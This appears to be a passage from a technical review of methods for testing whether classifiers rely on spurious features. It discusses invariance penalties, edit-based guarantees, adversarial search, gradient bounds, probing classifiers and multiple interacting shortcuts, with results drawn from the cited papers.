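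The difference mattered when Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The probability error of the network trained only on transformed images rose quickly, even with slight blending, while the errors of the other two stayed low. The invariance that the network trained only on transformed images had learned on digits did not extend far beyond them.

The penalty closed this gap but lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for rotations and 3.1 for shifts. Invariance itself cannot explain the drop, since the network with shared weights was exactly invariant and the most accurate. Moskalev and colleagues attribute it to a general loss of sensitivity. The largest factor by which a small input change could alter the output was considerably smaller in the penalised networks, even when they divided the penalty by the size of the logits.

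Their proof does not explain this general loss of sensitivity. It considers a one-layer linear network, one image $x$ and its transformed version $x'$. Minimising the penalty removes the network's response to the direction $x-x'$ and leaves its response to every perpendicular direction unchanged, which is what a designer would want. The loss is therefore an experimental finding without a proven cause. A network that hardly responds to anything will also pass the test, so the results mean little without the network's accuracy.

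### When the replacement itself is unreliable

Sharing weights requires a known set of transformations. For most spurious features nobody can write these down, so testers have to edit the inputs instead. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, had generative models edit photographs and other models check the results. Of the edits that the checking models accepted, only 14% to 43% changed the type of background. A classifier that relied entirely on the background would have kept its answer on the rest, so a test with these edits would understate its reliance.

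Edits can also cause false alarms, because any large change to an image may change the score. Alavi first compared the effect of each edit with that of minor pixel changes. By that standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping a background for another of the same type, looked like evidence of a shortcut. Alavi then used placebo edits as the baseline, which removed these false alarms.

Alavi also derives a guarantee that allows for bad edits. A classifier can be wrong on an edited image only if it was wrong on the original or if the edit changed its prediction. Let $\Gamma$ be the share of accepted edits that change the prediction, and $\delta$ the share that damage the core feature, which a person estimates by checking a sample. Apart from sampling error,

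$$\text{error on valid edits}\ \le\ \text{error on originals}+\frac{\Gamma}{1-\delta}.$$

The division accounts for the worst case, in which every changed prediction came from a valid edit. The guarantee assumes that images with valid, accepted edits are representative of all images, and it applies to single edits rather than combinations.

The guarantee held in all 20 cases on photographs of birds, but its upper limits on the error rate were 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured rates were 1.6% to 1.8%. Much of this gap comes from the allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 images for each estimate and 95% confidence, the formula adds about 4.5 percentage points to each of the two terms, even for a classifier that makes no errors and whose predictions never change. For such a classifier, an exact binomial bound would add only about 0.4 points to each term.

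### Searching for the worst replacement

A replacement test uses typical values of the feature, while a stricter test of functional invariance searches for the value that causes the most errors. Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *H-SPLID*, placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to identify the left one. The network was 96.9% accurate on ordinary test images. When a gradient search altered the pixels of the right digit to cause errors, accuracy fell to 31.8%.

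The right digit was irrelevant to the label, so the network had no shortcut to learn from it. The network had never seen right digits like the altered ones, and nothing in training constrained its output on them. This matters more when an attacker might choose the worst possible pixels than when images come from a new hospital's scanner, which will not change them in the worst possible way.

Miklautz and colleagues' training method, H-SPLID, learns to divide the representation into a part that the classifier uses and a part that it ignores. Extra terms in the objective make the first part depend less on the input and the second part depend less on the label. The resulting network, trained without masks or attacked images, was 97.1% accurate on ordinary images and 87.5% accurate under the attack. H-SPLID cannot separate a feature from a spurious context that always accompanies it.

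If a search fails to find the worst change, the classifier looks more robust than it is. Miklautz and colleagues took photographs of four kinds of animal and altered a block of background in each to cause errors. When each pixel could change by up to half its range, a standard network was 51.3% accurate under a simple gradient search but 21.0% accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of searches. A network trained with H-SPLID was 68.5% accurate under the simple search and 48.8% under AutoAttack.

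H-SPLID's accuracy under the simple search rose to 72.3% when pixels could change by their whole range. Under an exact search, accuracy could not rise as the set of allowed changes grew, because a larger set includes all the smaller ones. The simple search took ten steps of 0.0156, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.16 of its range from the starting point, far less than allowed.

The improvement was smaller with real backgrounds. ImageNet-9 is a set of photographs with a version that puts the objects on random backgrounds. Switching to that version lowered a standard network's accuracy by 22.8 points and H-SPLID's by 17.2, which means that much of the dependence on background remained.

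### Gradients at the training points and over a region

Measuring the input gradient tests local insensitivity. Heo and colleagues did this on Decoy-MNIST to find out why the gradient penalty and interval-bound training worked so much better together than apart. For each training image, they computed the length of the gradient over the decoy's pixels and its ratio to the length over the digit's pixels. The medians were:

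| Training method | Gradient on the decoy | Ratio of decoy to digit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| Interval bounds | 6.7 | 0.05 |

The penalty gave a much smaller gradient on the decoy than interval bounds did, but a larger ratio of decoy gradient to digit gradient, because it had also suppressed the gradient on the digit. Dividing the decoy gradient by the ratio gives a digit gradient of very roughly 0.009 with the penalty and 130 with interval bounds. The ratio does not depend on the scale of the logits, so it is the better guide to how much a network relies on the decoy relative to the digit. However, the two networks had nearly the same worst-group accuracy despite their different ratios.

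Neither number measures how the network behaves between the training points. Two typical MNIST digits are about 10 units apart in pixel space, so a constant gradient of 0.009 would change the output by only about 0.1 from one to the other. The penalised network must therefore either have tiny scores or change its output mostly between the training points, where the test doesn't measure the gradient.

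Ghitu and colleagues extended the test to a region by using interval bounds to enclose every gradient that could occur when the masked pixels change within a set radius. They then compared the enclosure's average width for masked pixels with that for core pixels. The table gives the ratio of the two widths, with the width for masked pixels in brackets. "Skin patches" is their dataset of skin images with planted patches.

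| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Skin patches | ISIC | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.497 (500) | 0.851 (6,700) | 0.933 (0.42) | 0.909 (4,000) |
| Gradient penalty | 0.565 (4.4) | 0.992 (5,800) | 0.835 (0.0017) | 0.970 (4,500) |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 0.536 (3.4) | 0.785 (2,900) | 0.941 (2.9) | 0.904 (1,100) |
| Adv-R4 | 0.321 (2.0) | 0.985 (3,500) | 0.889 (0.40) | 0.733 (1,800) |
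| Cert-R4 | 0.024 (0.93) | 0.003 (1.3) | 0.842 (0.90) | 0.914 (89) |

The width measures how much the gradient could vary rather than how large it is, as do the approximations used to train the R4 methods. A small width is therefore reassuring only if the gradient at the image itself is also small.

Cert-R4 reduced the ratio to almost nothing on the two datasets with planted shortcuts, as expected for a method that trains on these bounds. It barely improved the ratio on the photographs. For the leaves, its ratio was no better than ERM's, although the width for masked pixels fell from 4,000 to 89 and Cert-R4 had the best worst-group accuracy. On ISIC, the gradient penalty had the lowest ratio of the five methods and a tiny width. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that this network had become insensitive to the whole image, including the core region.

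The ratios for photographs may stay near 1 because of how the bounds are computed. To get a pixel's width, the program multiplies the size of each weight connecting the pixel to a first-layer unit by the uncertainty about that unit's gradient, then adds up the results. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so masked and core pixels have similar weights, and their widths tend to be similar whatever the network relies on. Heo and colleagues used convolutional networks for ISIC and the leaves. If Ghitu and colleagues did too, the ratio is weak evidence about what their networks rely on in those datasets.

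A successful search proves that the output depends on the feature, but a failed search does not rule out dependence. A tight certified bound can rule it out, but the bounds are loose, and a loose bound cannot establish either dependence or invariance.

### Recovering the feature with a probe

A probe tests whether information about a feature has been removed from a classifier's representation, but people also take its accuracy as evidence of whether the classifier uses the feature. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe can be accurate when the classifier doesn't use the feature and inaccurate when it does.

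The earlier max-margin example can illustrate both failures. Suppose the spurious feature $x_s$ agrees with the label $y$ in 80% of examples, which are all hard and have $x_c=y$. In the other 20%, $x_s$ disagrees with $y$, and $x_c=3y$. One classifier represents each example by $x_c$ alone, and another by the sum $x_c+x_s$.

A probe can recover $x_s$ more accurately from the first classifier, which is functionally invariant to it, than from the second, whose score depends on it. In the training data, $x_c$ is 1 or $-3$ only when $x_s=1$, and $-1$ or 3 only when $x_s=-1$, so a flexible probe on the first classifier recovers $x_s$ perfectly. For the second classifier, the sum $x_c+x_s$ equals $2y$ in every training example, so no probe can do better than 80%, the accuracy of guessing $x_s$ from the label.

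A linear probe would reach 80% on both, so its accuracy would not distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general result under their assumptions: for any representation without the unwanted concept, there is another that depends on it, gives the same probe accuracy and has a larger margin on the main task. In the example, the margins for weights of equal length are 1 and 1.41, respectively. Training a representation until a probe fails can therefore favour one that depends on the unwanted concept. On two sets of tweets, such adversarial training did not significantly reduce reliance on the author's gender or race.

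Probes can also learn shortcuts. Kumar and colleagues consider a representation with separate features for the concept and the main task, where the concept's features alone identify the concept perfectly. A max-margin probe for the concept still uses the main-task features if they help on the hardest examples, for the same reason that ERM uses a background it does not need.

Amnesic probing deletes the directions that a probe uses to detect a concept and checks whether the classifier's accuracy falls. This test can wrongly indicate that a classifier relies on the concept. Kumar and colleagues applied it to classifiers they had trained on data where the concept never varied, so the classifiers did not use it. On MultiNLI, where the concept was the presence of negation words, repeated deletion still reduced these classifiers to guessing whenever the concept and the label were correlated in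 the probe's data.

Stopping the deletions early was no safer. In a synthetic task where sentence length was the concept, the classifier's accuracy began to fall only after several deletions. By that point, changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This was more than before any deletion, because the deletions had mixed the two kinds of feature.

Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score, $|1-A/A^*|$, as an alternative. $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on examples where the usual correlation fails, and $A^*$ is the accuracy on the same examples of a reference classifier trained on data where the concept never varies. In the synthetic task, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing the sentence length. They also suggest checking that any removal method leaves a classifier unchanged if it already ignores the concept.

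A probe's result also depends on the type of classifier used as the probe. *Chroma-VAE* (2022) trains an autoencoder with two groups of latent variables. A classifier trained on only the first group causes that group to encode the shortcut. A new classifier, which the paper describes as shortcut-invariant, then learns from only the second group.

Pal and colleagues, whose SITAR competes with this method, found that the method lost most of its robustness when the new classifier was logistic regression or a small neural network instead of a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. They explain that the second group still contains the shortcut, but on a smaller scale.

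A nearest-neighbour probe might suggest that colour is gone from a representation when a linear probe could still find it. If the colour coordinate shrinks to a hundredth of its size, it contributes a ten-thousandth as much to squared distances, so the other coordinates determine which examples are neighbours. A linear classifier can still use colour as before by making its weight on that coordinate 100 times larger, unless strong weight decay prevents this. "Invariant Risk Minimization" describes the same problem with penalising the distance to the best final classifier.

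### Several spurious features at once

All these tests require someone to name the feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that the usual evaluations confirm only that a model avoids specific known shortcuts. The remaining shortcuts can become more of a problem as a result. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that methods that suppress one shortcut amplify reliance on others, both on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a benchmark with several controlled shortcuts. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for mask-based methods.

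Alavi's analysis suggests that accuracy can show this pattern even when the classifier's response to the other shortcut has not changed. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, shape contributes 1.1 to the log-odds and colour 1.7. An added patch that agrees with the label 80% of the time contributes 1.4. When only the patch is misleading, the score for the correct class is $1.1+1.7-1.4=1.4$, so the prediction is right. If training removes the response to colour, the score falls to $1.1-1.4=-0.3$, and the prediction is wrong.

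The weight on the patch is unchanged, so flipping the patch changes the score by 2.8 both before and after, but colour no longer overrides it. Measuring only accuracy on images with a misleading patch would therefore wrongly suggest that reliance on the patch had grown. In the worst case, where colour and patch are both misleading, the score improves from $-2.0$ to $-0.3$. Alavi proves for a linear model of this kind that worst-group accuracy never falls as training neutralises more shortcuts, although accuracy on particular groups can fall.

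Photographs gave similar results. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark as a second shortcut, then trained networks on images with one or both shortcuts randomised. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Shortcuts randomised in training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 93.5 | – | 93.4 |
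| Watermark | – | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Randomising one shortcut increased the damage the other did on its own, but performance on the worst group improved each time. These experiments replaced the shortcuts rather than penalising gradients, but the same arithmetic should apply to any method that removes one feature's contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

Accuracy can fall much further when there are more shortcuts. Alavi planted eight shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs and randomised four of them in training. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. The shortcuts were also hard to detect one at a time, because when one changed, the other seven usually kept the prediction the same. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the score found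 all eight.
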